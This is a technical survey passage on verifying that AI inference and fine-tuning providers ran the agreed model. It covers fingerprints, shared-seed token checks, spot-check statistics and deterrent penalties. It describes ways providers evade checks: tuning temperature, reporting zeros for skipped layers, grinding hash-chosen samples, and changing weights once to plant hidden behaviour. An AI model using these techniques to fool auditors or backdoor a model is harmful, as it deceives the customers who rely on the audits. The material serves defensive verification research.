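Even a gap of 1.4 does not prove cheating. When Karvonen and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B honestly, the gap exceeded 0.21 for one token in 1,000 and 1.89 for one in 10,000, so the frequency of gaps of at least 1.4 was between those two rates. With the weights quantized to 4 bits, just under one token in 100 had a gap that large. The verifier therefore averages the scores of typically hundreds or thousands of tokens and compares the average with honest runs. It caps very large scores so that a few outliers do not dominate the average.

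The cap also handles infinite scores. Many servers discard unlikely tokens before sampling, for example by keeping only the 50 most probable. If the provider's token is just inside this limit on its own machine but just outside it on the verifier's, its score is infinite. This happened to about 5 in 10,000 honestly generated tokens for the two 8-billion-parameter models tested.

### Why nearly all honest tokens match

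In most honest configurations, over 98% of tokens matched. The noise is identical for both parties, so rounding can change the choice only where the winner's lead is tiny. For a small gap δ and a temperature of 1, the properties of the waiting times give

chance of a lead below δ ≈ δ × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + …),

where the p's are the token probabilities. The sum in brackets is the chance that two independent draws would give different tokens. It is close to 0 when the model is nearly sure of the next word and 0.5 when two words are equally likely.

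Karvonen and colleagues in effect measured this sum by letting a provider use the wrong seed. For Qwen3-8B, 79% of the tokens still matched, because most words in a text are easy to predict, so the sum averages about 0.21. If rounding shifts each logit by up to 0.02, only leads below 0.04 can reverse, and these occur at 0.04 × 0.21, or about 0.8%, of positions. That is roughly the mismatch rate in honest runs of this model. Not all of these leads reverse, so the real shifts are probably somewhat larger than 0.02.

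The honest runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, varied more. The verifier ran vLLM on an H200. It matched 97% of tokens when the provider used an A100, and 95% when the provider used an H200 but ran the model with Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM. In the Hugging Face run, one token in 100 had a gap above 2.26, compared with 1.35 for a provider that quantized the model to 4 bits, so by this measure the honest provider looked worse than the dishonest one.

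Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face run out of their main set of honest configurations because they judged its deviations too large to treat as noise. They let the user decide whether differences between implementations are acceptable. This is reasonable only if the agreement between customer and provider specifies the software as well as the model. Otherwise the verifier must either widen its tolerance until real quantization passes or reject a provider who broke no rule.

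### What Token-DiFR requires and shows

Token-DiFR needs no extra data from the provider and can be applied to old answers, but the verifier needs the model's weights, the exact sampling program and the seed. The customer should choose the seed, or fix the rule for choosing it, in advance. Otherwise the provider might try many seeds and keep one that suited the text it had already produced.

Without the provider's cooperation over seeds, a customer can still request answers at temperature 0, where the noise disappears and the score is the gap between two logits. But the provider can recognise such requests, answer them honestly and cheat on all the others.

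Speculative decoding also complicates verification. To save time, a small draft model proposes several tokens for the large model to check. The standard version leaves the large model's output probabilities unchanged, but each token can arise in one of three ways: the large model accepts a proposal, replaces a rejected one, or adds a token of its own after accepting them all. The provider would have to record which case applied at each position so that the verifier could repeat the right calculation. Karvonen and colleagues sketch such a check but do not test it.

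A low score shows that the answer is, token for token, almost what the agreed model and sampler would have produced from this seed, but not which model produced it. If a cheaper model happens to pick the same token as the agreed one, the verifier has no evidence against it, and the customer has lost nothing at that position. A fingerprint does show that somebody ran the agreed model, though it does not show how the tokens were chosen. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both where the stakes are high.

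### Prime Intellect's training runs

Prime Intellect, the company where Ong and colleagues developed TOPLOC, has used it to check work done on strangers' GPUs. Its INTELLECT-2 run in 2025 trained a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens what led to correct answers. Anyone could contribute a GPU to generate attempts, while a trusted cluster updated the weights. Generating the attempts took about 4.5 times as much computation as the updates, so most of the computation ran on machines the company did not control.

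Each contributor sent fingerprints with its text, which slowed generation by about 1%. Trusted validators checked a random selection of the submissions, usually within a minute. If a submission failed, the system penalised the contributor and removed it from the pool.

A fingerprint does not show which model wrote the text, so Jaghouar and colleagues added a check on the probabilities that the right model assigns to the chosen tokens. When the right model wrote the text, most of these probabilities are close to 1, and lower probabilities are progressively rarer. If a smaller model wrote it, a second cluster appears near 0, from tokens that the right model would hardly ever choose.

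Contributors could also save effort by ending an attempt early. The validators therefore required each attempt either to reach the maximum length or to finish with an end marker that the model gave a probability above 0.1. This rule can produce false alarms, since a contributor who samples honestly will sometimes draw an end marker with a probability of 5%. To prevent contributors from choosing easy problems, the system used the contributor's address, the training step and the number of earlier submissions to determine which problems they received.

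Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025) reports that the original TOPLOC could not detect altered sampling or text that came from elsewhere, and introduces a second version that uses reproducible Gumbel noise. It appeared some months before Karvonen and colleagues published Token-DiFR. The new version also covers models too large for one machine, where several contributors each hold some of the layers and pass activations along a chain. Validators accept the whole group's work if the final result passes. Otherwise, they replay the chain stage by stage and penalise the first contributor whose output is wrong. This resembles the search in a dispute game, except that a trusted validator does the rerunning.

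Prime Intellect used this version to produce a dataset of four million reasoning texts on 1,253 GPUs, ranging from gaming cards to H200s. Its *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) reports a false alarm rate of 0.000925%, or 37 penalties, and says the median check took about a twenty-fifth of the work of repeating the computation. Dividing 37 by four million gives exactly 0.000925%, so the company appears to have counted every penalty as a false alarm. If so, the run is good evidence that the tolerance suits honest contributors using a wide mix of hardware. It provides no evidence about how much cheating went undetected, because nobody knows how many contributors tried to cheat.

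*INTELLECT-3* (2025) is the technical report on a later training run. Its chapter on training infrastructure has sections on the training software, the problem sets, the isolated environments for running code and the GPU cluster, but none on TOPLOC.

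## Random spot checks when a single check can be wrong

Prime Intellect's validators reran only a random selection of the work they received, and such a sample can miss the dishonest part. A check that uses a tolerance can also be wrong about the work it does examine, by accepting cheating that resembles rounding error or rejecting honest work that differs more than usual. The rates of these errors affect how many checks a verifier needs, how far anyone can trust an accusation and how large a penalty must be to deter cheating.

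### Commit first, sample later

The practice of sampling a worker's results after it has committed to them is older than today's language models. *Algorithmic Mechanisms for Reliable Internet-based Computing under Collusion* (2013) describes a scheme by Du and colleagues for grid computing, in which many computers share a large task. The worker commits to its results with a Merkle tree, and the customer then recomputes a few randomly chosen results.

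Committing before the draw is not enough if the provider can influence the sample. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, show that it is unsafe to derive the sample from a hash of the commitment, even though this is simple and nobody has to supply random numbers. Their system cuts a model's run into chunks, commits to the activations between them and cryptographically proves a few randomly chosen chunks. If the hash chose the chunks, a provider could invent some activations, compute the hash to see which chunks it selects, and keep changing the invented numbers slightly until none of the selected chunks is false.

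For GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on a laptop. The invented activations made two neighbouring chunks false, out of the 25 that could be sampled. Even if the verifier checked 20 of the 25, the provider would need only 30 attempts on average, which would take less than half a second.

The random choice must therefore come from a source the provider doesn't control, after the provider has committed. The verifier can supply it, or both parties can use an unpredictable public source of random numbers. Each request must also have only one accepted commitment. Otherwise the provider could register many versions before the draw and then keep one whose false chunks the sample missed.

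Some auditors send their own test requests. In *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026), the auditor poses as an ordinary customer and asks the provider for a proof only after the answer has arrived. The tests must look like ordinary traffic. Otherwise the provider can answer only the tests honestly, as it could with requests at temperature 0. Hoque, Riya and colleagues (*The Fingerprinting Paradox*, 2026) found that providers can often recognise test queries built to be unusually sensitive to changes in a model, and that once recognised, these queries usually lose their advantage over ordinary inputs.

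### AFTUNE's blocks

AFTUNE, a system by Jin and colleagues, spot-checks both fine-tuning and inference. In training, its blocks span several steps as well as several layers, for example layers 5 to 8 during steps 17 to 24. For each step, the provider records the activations and gradients that enter and leave the block. It also records the block's weights and the optimizer's state (running averages that some training methods keep) before the first step and after the last. The provider keeps all these boundary states and sends their hashes to the client. In inference, each request counts as one step, and the provider records only activations.

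The client later picks some blocks to replay in the trusted enclave, a sealed-off part of the provider's processor. The enclave first checks that the recorded data matches the hashes bit for bit. It then replays each block and accepts the recorded output if its relative L2 distance from the replayed output is at most τ. Only the verdict leaves the enclave, so the client can check a proprietary model without seeing its weights. The enclave in the tests had 16 gigabytes of memory, which is enough for one block but not for a whole large model in training.

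The provider computes the hashes itself, so a matching hash shows only that the data have not changed since it hashed them. Evidence that a block's inputs are correct comes from the neighbouring blocks that produced them. This chain leads back to a published hash of the base model and to the client's own training data.

If nobody checks a false block, the blocks after it can still pass, because they are computed correctly from false values. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) likewise notes that one false step in fine-tuning can change every later state without making any later step wrong. The chance of detection therefore depends on how many blocks the provider computed falsely, not on how far the effects spread.

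The table shows what the recording and checking required when Jin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 2,048 examples.

| Block size | Added training time | Storage | Time to check one block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 4 steps | 36% | 201 GB | 21 s |
| 4 layers, 8 steps | 21% | 146 GB | 48 s |
| 4 layers, 16 steps | 18% | 131 GB | 76 s |

Larger blocks leave fewer boundaries to hash and store, but they take longer to check and accumulate more rounding error. Without recording, the whole run took 63 seconds on a GPU, so checking a single block of the middle size takes about three quarters as long as the run itself. Checking every block would be possible but slow, even with several enclaves in parallel. For inference, recording added 4% to 15% to the response times of the two language models tested.

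### How many blocks to check

Suppose a run has N blocks, the provider computed k of them falsely, and the client checks a randomly chosen fraction π. Each false block stays out of the sample with probability 1 − π, so if every check gives the right verdict,

chance of detection ≈ 1 − (1 − π)ᵏ.

Jin and colleagues give the example of 100 false blocks among 1,000, with 1% of the blocks checked. The formula gives 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. The exact figure is 65%, because the client checks exactly ten different blocks, and the chance that all ten are honest is

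900/1,000 × 899/999 × … × 891/991 ≈ 0.35.

If only one block were false, the same ten checks would find it 1% of the time. A provider is therefore least likely to be caught if it cheats in as few blocks as possible, but some kinds of cheating necessarily affect many blocks. The next table gives the detection rates that Jin and colleagues calculated for Llama-3.1-8B with blocks of four layers and eight steps.

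| Cheat | Blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skip half of the training steps | 5% | 99.3% |
| Skip a quarter of the training steps | 5% | 87.3% |
| Replace every layer during one step | 20% | 87.3% |
| Change a tenth of the weights during one step | 50% | 50.0% |

Skipping steps saves the most computation and is the easiest to detect, because it makes every block in those steps false. Changing a few weights once saves no computation, but it may be enough to plant a hidden behaviour in the model.

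A client that knows where a cheat must occur can concentrate its checks there. In one published attack that Jin and colleagues consider, 1,401 poisoned training examples would affect at least 22 of the blocks where data enter the network. Checking 10% of these input blocks would detect the attack 90% of the time and would take much less work than checking 10% of all blocks.

Clues from the training records are less reliable. Xia and colleagues rank steps by how much the reported loss changed and how large the weight update was, then draw most of the sample from the most unusual 15%. Their replay has to match bit for bit, so it needs no tolerance. In one 100-step run, a provider had quadrupled the learning rate at five steps. The auditor needed 12 checks for a 90% chance of sampling at least one of them, compared with 37 under uniform sampling, and the audit took 49% less time. When the provider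 had skipped five updates instead, none of them ranked among the most unusual steps. The auditor then needed 46 checks for the same 90% chance, and the audit took 38% longer than with uniform sampling. Choosing these sample sizes also required knowing the cheat in advance, which a real auditor would not.

Repeated audits can make up for a small sample if each has its own random draw. In Lim and Yong's test with Llama-2-70B, the verifier sampled 3 of 161 chunks, so one audit would have a 1.9% chance of finding a single false chunk. If the provider cheated this way every time, 37 independent audits would have a 50% chance of catching it, and 160 would have a 95% chance. But their system can combine a dozen requests into one proof, and these requests share a single draw, so counting them as twelve audits would greatly overstate the chance of detection.

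### Checks that miss a cheat

With a tolerance, a check can accept a false block. If this happens with probability m, each false block leads to detection only when the client samples it and the check also rejects it, so

chance of detection ≈ 1 − (1 − π(1 − m))ᵏ.

In the example with 100 false blocks and 1% sampled, the chance of detection falls from 63% to 39% if checks miss half of the false blocks, and to 10% if they miss nine in ten. If checks miss half, the client can restore the original 63% by doing twice as many.

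That remedy assumes that misses are independent. But the same cheat may produce an error of similar size in every block. If that error is always below the tolerance, m is 1 and no amount of sampling will reveal the cheat.

Guo and colleagues argue that even a very weak check can be enough for a large service. Suppose a provider cheats on 10% of requests and the check catches 1% of the dishonest answers. Each audit then has a 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 chance of catching the provider, and about 3,000 audits give a 95% chance of catching it at least once. With a perfect check, 29 audits would be enough, but 3,000 is still very few for a service that handles billions of requests a day.

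However, the example assumes that the check never raises a false alarm. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, 3,000 audits of an honest provider would also produce at least one alarm 95% of the time.

### How many accusations are false

The share of accusations that are false depends on how common cheating is. Suppose verifiers check 10,000 jobs, and each check has a 0.1% chance of flagging an honest job and a 95% chance of flagging a dishonest one. If 1% of the jobs are dishonest, the checks catch 95 of the 100 dishonest jobs and wrongly flag about 10 of the 9,900 honest ones, so about one accusation in ten is false.

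| Dishonest jobs | Cheats caught | Honest jobs flagged | False share of accusations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9.9 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 10.0 | 51% |
| 0.01% | 0.95 | 10.0 | 91% |

The check is equally accurate in all three rows. When deterrence works, fewer providers cheat but the number of false alarms stays the same, so each accusation is less likely to be correct.

Checking several blocks per job also raises the number of false alarms. If each block has a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and the client checks ten, about 1% of honest jobs will fail at least one check. The false-alarm rate for a single block must therefore be well below the acceptable rate for a whole job.

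Showing that a false-alarm rate is low enough takes many honest runs. Yao and colleagues had no false alarms in 1,000 honest runs of TAO, but a true rate of 0.3% would produce that result about 5% of the time. If the true rate were 0.3% and 0.1% of jobs were dishonest, about three in four accusations would be false. Prime Intellect's much larger run had a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000. Jin and colleagues argue that false alarms in AFTUNE are unlikely because harmful changes to the weights are much larger than rounding error, but they do not report a measured rate.

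An auditor can also wait for more evidence before accusing anyone. Two audits that look for overcharging on tokens do this. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) uses 20 questions by default and one evidence threshold for the whole service. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) keeps a running score that starts at 1 and can rise or fall with each query. The auditor can stop as soon as the score passes 20. If the provider is honest, the score does not grow on average, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however many queries the auditor makes. A threshold of 1,000 would lower that limit to 0.1% but require more queries to catch a cheat.

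Accumulating evidence across checks helps against chance errors but not against a badly calibrated tolerance. If an honest provider uses a new GPU type or kernel, its results may exceed the tolerance in every check, and the evidence against it will then grow as it would against a dishonest one.

### The smallest penalty that deters cheating

In TAO, a provider who loses a dispute forfeits a penalty S from its deposit. Let R be the payment for a job, C the cost of doing it honestly and C′ the cost of a cheaper substitute. If a dishonest job leads to the penalty with probability d and an honest one with probability f, the provider can expect to earn

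R − C − f·S from honest work, and

R − C′ − d·S from cheating.

Honesty pays better when

S > (C − C′)/(d − f).

The minimum penalty is the saving from cheating divided by the difference between the detection probability d and the false-alarm rate. In TAO, d is the share of jobs that someone checks multiplied by the share of cheats that a check catches. Suppose an honest run costs 1 and the substitute costs 0.3, so cheating saves 0.7. Suppose also that someone checks 5% of all jobs and that 0.1% of honest jobs end in a penalty.

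| Cheats that a check misses | Detection probability d | Minimum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5% | 14 |
| half | 2.5% | 29 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 175 |
| 98% or more | 0.1% or less | no penalty works |

In the last row, an honest provider is at least as likely to lose its deposit as a dishonest one, so a larger penalty does not make honesty more attractive.

False alarms also limit the size of the penalty, because honest providers will leave if their expected losses exceed their profit. With a profit of 0.02 per job and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the penalty can be at most 20, which allows a penalty of 14 but not one of 29. Yao and colleagues state this condition but omit it from their final range for the penalty, where the only upper limit is the deposit.

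The formula also applies the false-alarm rate to every honest job, including unchecked jobs, which cannot raise a false alarm. If 5% of jobs are checked, a rate of 0.1% across all jobs means that 2% of checks give a false alarm. If the rate were instead 0.1% per check, the minimum penalty would still be about 14, but the upper limit would rise from 20 to 400.

TAO relies on checks by voluntary challengers and on random audits funded by customers' fees. A successful challenger receives part of the penalty, and Yao and colleagues require this reward to exceed the cost of checking. If a check costs 1 and the challenger receives half the penalty, a penalty above 2 covers the cost of checking a dishonest job. But the challenger can't tell which jobs are dishonest without rerunning them. If 1% of jobs are dishonest, it must check 100 on average to find one, so the penalty would have to exceed 200.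 The paid audits are therefore essential where cheating is rare.

The audits may also give committee members a financial reason to convict. Each member receives a fee if the committee clears the provider and a share of the penalty if it finds the provider guilty. Yao and colleagues require both payments to cover the member's costs, but not to be equal. If five members share half of a penalty of 14, each receives 1.4, which may be far more than the fee. Paying each member 1.4 for either verdict would remove this incentive, but if 5% of jobs are audited, it would add about 0.35 to the cost of every job.

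## Whether a cheaper model, lower precision or skipped work passes as rounding noise

More spot checks do not catch cheating whose errors always stay below the tolerance, so a verifier needs to know how large an error each kind of cheating produces. Using a different model changes almost every activation. Slightly lower precision can change activations about as little as using a different GPU does, and skipping some of the work on long texts changes the result less than rounding does.

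### Swapped models and altered prompts

A provider can save a lot of money by replacing the model with a cheaper one. Zhang and colleagues audited one reseller that charged the official price for GPT-5, but its answers appeared to come from GLM-4-9B, a low-cost open model.

TOPLOC easily detects such a swap if the verifier has the weights of the promised model. Ong and colleagues compared fingerprints from four models. When the provider and the verifier ran the same model, at most 19 of the 128 exponents differed. When they ran different models, at least 125 differed, which is far above the threshold of 38 and about as many as random numbers would produce.

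A provider can also add hidden instructions to the customer's prompt. The verifier processes the text without them, so its activations differ from the provider's. At least 95 exponents differed when the hidden instruction was to advertise a vitamin supplement, 74 when it was to avoid talking about homelessness and poverty, and 67 for a short instruction to praise tacos. Ong and colleagues expect minor changes to a prompt, or a little extra fine-tuning of the right model, to be much harder to detect.

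### Lower precision

TOPLOC detects a provider that ran bf16 when the verifier ran fp32, but not the reverse. In the first case, the mean mantissa difference was at least 27,892, against a limit of 256 for fp32. These numbers are large because fp32 stores 23 mantissa bits, compared with 7 for bf16. When the provider ran fp32 and the verifier bf16, the fingerprint passed. This is harmless because the provider used more precision than it promised. For fp8 against bf16, the margin was small in preliminary experiments. Ong and colleagues think the two may be reliably distinguishable only if both parties use the same hardware setup and attention kernel. They did not test compressed KV caches.

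Karvonen and colleagues tested these smaller reductions on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B. For each model, they generated answers to 2,000 prompts in nine main configurations, with up to about a million tokens per configuration. The five honest configurations were the agreed setup (bf16 in vLLM on one H200) and four variants with other GPUs, several GPUs or Hugging Face's software. The other four used 4-bit weights, an fp8 KV cache, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1, or the wrong random seed. The verifier always used the agreed setup.

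The table shows how well Token-DiFR, which compares sampled tokens under a shared seed, separated honest from dishonest runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The columns marked "strict" cover only false-alarm rates below 1%.

| Tokens checked | 4-bit weights | 4-bit weights, strict | fp8 cache | fp8 cache, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.792 | 0.832 | 0.537 |
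| 300 | 0.999 | 0.977 | 0.922 | 0.587 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.718 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.930 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Karvonen and colleagues report an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens for detecting 4-bit weights. A verifier who needs a low false-alarm rate should plan for closer to 1,000. For the two smaller models, an fp8 cache typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. Detection takes this many tokens because most of them match despite the lower precision, about 97% with an fp8 cache and 92% with 4-bit weights.

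Activation fingerprints provide evidence even when the tokens match. With Activation-DiFR, two fingerprints were enough to detect 4-bit weights in Qwen3-30B-A3B with an AUC above 0.999, and sixteen were enough for an fp8 cache.

Running the whole model in fp8 can save much more than compressing the cache, and it is probably at least as hard to detect. In all three models, its Token-DiFR scores were about the same as those for an fp8 cache or slightly lower.

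### Distances between logits

Unlike TOPLOC and the DiFR methods, IMMACULATE is meant for providers who keep their weights secret. For each request, the provider commits to the logits used to choose each token and expert. If an auditor later picks that request, the provider reruns it at full precision, forcing the model to make the same choices. The provider then proves how far apart the two sets of logits are.

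Guo and colleagues mainly use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the served model assigns probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% to three tokens, and the reference assigns them 52%, 36% and 12%, the distance is (0.08 + 0.06 + 0.02)/2 = 0.08. The next table shows how often the distance exceeded 0.1.

| Promised model | Honest bf16 | fp8 | Smaller model |
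|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 0.017% | 1.7% | 11% (Llama-3-8B) |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.17% | 4.8% | 28% (Qwen3-14B) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.074% | 5.5% | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.0066% | 1.6% | not tested |

Large distances were 28 to 240 times as common in fp8 as in bf16 but still rare, so a single answer often contains too few to prove anything. Guo and colleagues flag a request if too large a share of its steps exceeds a limit. They chose the limits to flag at least 5% of fp8 requests in a calibration set with as few false alarms as possible. On new requests, the rule flagged 1.3% to 10.3% of those answered in fp8 and 42% to 99% of those answered by a smaller model.

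To make up for the low rates, Guo and colleagues suggest running 3,000 audits a day and allowing up to three flagged requests. A provider who uses fp8 for 10% of its answers would average about three flagged requests a day and would exceed the limit on about one day in three. Its chance of staying within the limit every day for a month would be a few in a million.

The estimate that fewer than one honest request in 100,000 raises a false alarm is extrapolated from a few thousand requests, none of which raised one. At that rate, an honest provider would almost never exceed the limit, but if the true rate were one in 1,000, it would exceed the limit as often as the cheating provider.

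Recording the logits reduced the service's throughput by at most 1%. The proof runs in a processor's secure enclave and takes 400 to 900 times as long as the original answer, so the method depends on auditing only a tiny share of requests.

### Tuning the temperature to pass

If the provider does not share its random seed, a verifier can measure how improbable the answer is under the promised model, usually with cross-entropy. This is the average of −ln p over the answer's tokens, where p is the probability the verifier's model gives each one. Karvonen and colleagues found that detecting deviations such as quantization this way can take five to ten times as many tokens as a check that uses the seed.

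It is also easy to evade. A quantized model tends to produce tokens that are less likely under the original model, which raises the average. The provider can bring the average back down by lowering the temperature, which favors likelier tokens. For Qwen3-8B, the average was 0.37 to 0.38 in honest runs and 0.40 with 4-bit weights. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.89 reduced the 4-bit model's average to 0.37.

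In Llama-3.1-8B, the same trick lowered the average score from 0.56 to 0.46, below the honest value of about 0.51. The test did not flag this because it counted only high scores as suspicious. A test that also rejected low scores might have caught that attempt, but not a better-tuned one. The trick does not work against Token-DiFR, whose average score rose in both models, from 0.05 to 0.06 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.04 to 0.05 for Llama.

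In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) allow for the provider's choice of temperature. They score how surprising each answer is compared with a typical sample from the promised model. They then pick the temperature at which the scores average about zero over the batch, and count the answers that still score more than three standard deviations above what is expected from that model. This works when a provider sends only some requests to a cheaper model, because those answers stand out. The test is less suited to detecting a slight loss of precision in every answer.

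Text alone can sometimes reveal lower precision, depending on the prompt. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tested a small Qwen3 model that a provider ran in 4 bits instead of 16. With a prompt that allows many different answers, an auditor would need about 72 queries to detect a provider that made this switch for 10% of requests. With a prompt that nearly always gets the same answer, the difference was barely above the false-alarm rate.

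### Which differences count as honest

All these thresholds depend on which runs the verifier calls honest. Accepting more kinds of hardware and software widens the honest range, and some cheats then fall inside it. Karvonen and colleagues calibrated Token-DiFR for Qwen3-30B-A3B on three sets of honest runs:

| Honest runs in the calibration | Temperature of 1.1 | fp8 cache | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
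| vLLM on one H200 | detected | detected | detected |
| vLLM on H200s and A100s | missed | detected | detected |
| the same, plus Hugging Face | missed | hard to detect | detected |

Even without Hugging Face, scores from honest runs vary widely. When the provider honestly ran this model on a single A100, its average score was 0.02, the same as for an fp8 cache on an H200. The verifier can still distinguish the two with enough tokens, probably because it caps the rare, very large gaps that account for much of the A100's average. But for the two smaller models, pooling different hardware and software made almost no difference to detection.

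Karvonen and colleagues used the fp8 cache as the standard for excluding Hugging Face from their main results, so a cheat they wanted to catch helped determine which runs counted as honest. For everyday use, however, they suggest that a verifier could accept as much variation as an fp8 cache or a slightly changed temperature produces. A provider could then use an fp8 cache without risking detection.

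Mei and colleagues count models with fp8 and 4-bit weights as legitimate in their calibration, whereas Guo and colleagues treat fp8 as cheating and Karvonen and colleagues treat both as cheating. The calibration also includes penalties that discourage a model from repeating itself, because real services use them. Without those penalties, the test flagged the model developer's own service in 27% of audits with short answers. With them, it flagged no ordinary service in more than 3.5% of such audits.

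An honest provider can exceed an agreed tolerance just by using default settings. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a system that proves randomly chosen steps of a model's ordinary floating-point run. Its tolerances assume that matrix products accumulate in fp32, but PyTorch by default lets some of them keep partial sums in bf16. In honest runs of Qwen3-0.6B with that default, 2,268 of 3,024 rows from two types of matrix product exceeded the tolerance, by a factor of up to 31. Song estimates that accepting the default would require tolerances 5 to 40 times as loose, and instead requires providers to turn it off.

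Unless the customer and the provider have agreed on such settings beforehand, whoever chooses the calibration runs decides what counts as noise.

### Tests of commercial services

In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used Token-DiFR to check five public services that offered Llama-3.1-8B. They sent each service 2,000 prompts at temperature 0 and compared its scores with those from their own runs in bf16, in fp8, with an fp8 cache and with 4-bit weights.

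Groq's score lay between those of the bf16 run and the fp8-cache run, which is consistent with the near-bf16 precision Groq advertised. SiliconFlow advertised fp8, and its score was close to the fp8 run's. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra had higher scores. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template and system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. A high score therefore shows that a service departs from the verifier's specification, but not whether the departure saved money.

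Accidental differences can be large too. Karvonen and colleagues cite an evaluation by Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi K2 model. Some services reached only 61% to 72% similarity to the reference in how the model called software tools.

Mei and colleagues audited 26 services that ran Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B and that they classed as honest from documentation and a short test. Their method flagged each service in at most 6.9% of audits. They could not inspect the services, so some may have been dishonest in ways the short test missed. Services using 4-bit floating-point weights passed almost every audit with short answers, while a service that openly added its own system prompt failed 79% of them.

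To measure detection, they mixed in answers from other models. When 10% of answers came from a substitute, an audit of 200 requests detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. The hardest substitute to detect was Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the promised Qwen model. When it ran on its developer's platform and gave long answers, the test detected it at most 7% of the time, even when a quarter of the answers came from it.

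### Text written by a smaller model

Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC cannot detect a provider who generates the answer with a small model and uses the promised model only for prefill. DiFR's wrong-seed tests suggest that Activation-DiFR has the same weakness. At false-alarm rates below 1%, it detected the wrong seed no better than chance, even with 16 fingerprints, because the activations still matched the text.

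Token-DiFR detected the wrong seed in about 100 tokens, even though the model and temperature were correct. Text from a smaller model should be at least as easy to detect, but Karvonen and colleagues did not test one. They also did not test a provider that corrects only the small model's worst choices. Such a provider could keep its average score low by letting through tokens that the promised model nearly chose.

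A provider may honestly use a small model to write drafts if the large model corrects them, but skipping the corrections is cheating. This method, called speculative decoding, often makes generation two to three times as fast. Song's system allows a version in which the provider keeps the draft only up to the first token that differs from the large model's own choice under the agreed random noise. The final text is then what the large model would have chosen from the same logits, regardless of what wrote the draft.

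Standard speculative decoding sometimes accepts a draft token that the large model would not have picked with the same noise, so Song excludes this method. Karvonen and colleagues sketch a check for it, but the check is untested, and it is unclear how well it would distinguish an honest provider from one that accepts too many draft tokens.

Guo and colleagues argue that a provider cannot gain by committing to invented logits in IMMACULATE, because if it could compute more accurate logits within its budget, it could have served a better model for the same money. But they overlook that a provider can have a small model write the answer and then compute accurate logits in a parallel pass over the finished text, which takes less compute than generating it. As a second defence, IMMACULATE requires the committed logits and seed to reproduce every token. The provider would have to alter the logits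 wherever the small model chose a different token, and large alterations would show up in the distances.

### Skipped layers and skipped attention

Whether a verifier detects skipped work depends on how finely it checks the model's computation. Song tested several cheats on Qwen3-0.6B with six prompts and 48 generated tokens each. The table shows the share of the computation that fell outside tolerance when the verifier checked individual operators and when it checked only whole layers.

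| Cheat | Individual operators | Whole layers |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 82% | 100% |
| 4-bit weights | 68% | 76% |
| fp8 weights | 68% | 3% |
| Skip every second layer | 23% | 38% |
| Skip the same layers and report zeros | 0.01% | 38% |
| Use only the last 16 tokens as context | 8% | 0% |

With fp8 weights, every quantized matrix product fell far outside its own tolerance. A whole layer needs a looser tolerance because it combines the rounding errors of many operators, and most of the fp8 error fell within that looser tolerance. AFTUNE's blocks of several layers may have the same weakness.

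Checking individual operators can miss a skipped layer. The provider can report that the inputs to the layer's matrix products were all zeros, so the products are also zero and pass the check. Only the small operator that should have produced those inputs is wrong, and it accounts for so little computation that a spot check that picks operators in proportion to their computation would almost never select it. Song therefore also counts later work as faulty if it depends on a faulty operator a few steps earlier. Song calculates that the faulty share is then at least as large as the share of computation the provider skipped. In this example, the faulty share rises to at least 38%.

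Skipping part of the attention computation can go undetected even when each operator has its own tolerance. In a long text, attention gives most earlier tokens tiny weights. Leaving those tokens out can change the result by less than rounding does, so any tolerance that accepts honest rounding must also accept the omission.

Song measured how much computation a provider could save in Qwen3-4B by leaving out the least important tokens until the error reached half the tolerance. The saving was 12–15% of all computation with 4,096 tokens of context and 52–55% with 32,768, where attention accounts for most of the computation. If the provider must also report the total used to calculate the attention weights, the savings fall to 6–8% and 33–37%, because leaving out tokens makes that total smaller.

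These are upper limits, because the experiment used the true attention weights to decide which tokens to leave out. A real provider would have to predict those weights without doing the work it wants to skip, and Song did not measure how accurately this can be done. FlashProve-Next is not designed to prevent this kind of saving, but it requires each provider to publish the limit for its model at different context lengths.

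## Whether deliberate changes within the tolerance can alter the answer

A provider who skips part of the attention computation wants to save money and does not care how the result changes. Another provider might do all the work but add small changes to steer the answer, for example to make an advertising system place products where they do not belong. Changing the answer can be worth far more than the price of the job.

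The argument that tolerance-based checking prevents this has four premises:

1. Every step of the computation is within its tolerance.
2. The tolerances are small.
3. Small deviations stay small as they pass through the network.
4. A small deviation at the end does not change the answer.

If all four premises hold, the customer gets the right answer. Rerunning the steps can establish that each one is within tolerance, but whether the other three premises hold depends on the number format, the network and the input. Yao and colleagues include among TAO's security objectives that permitted deviations should not add up to a large error. They support this with experiments, not a proof.

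### A wrong result without a guilty step

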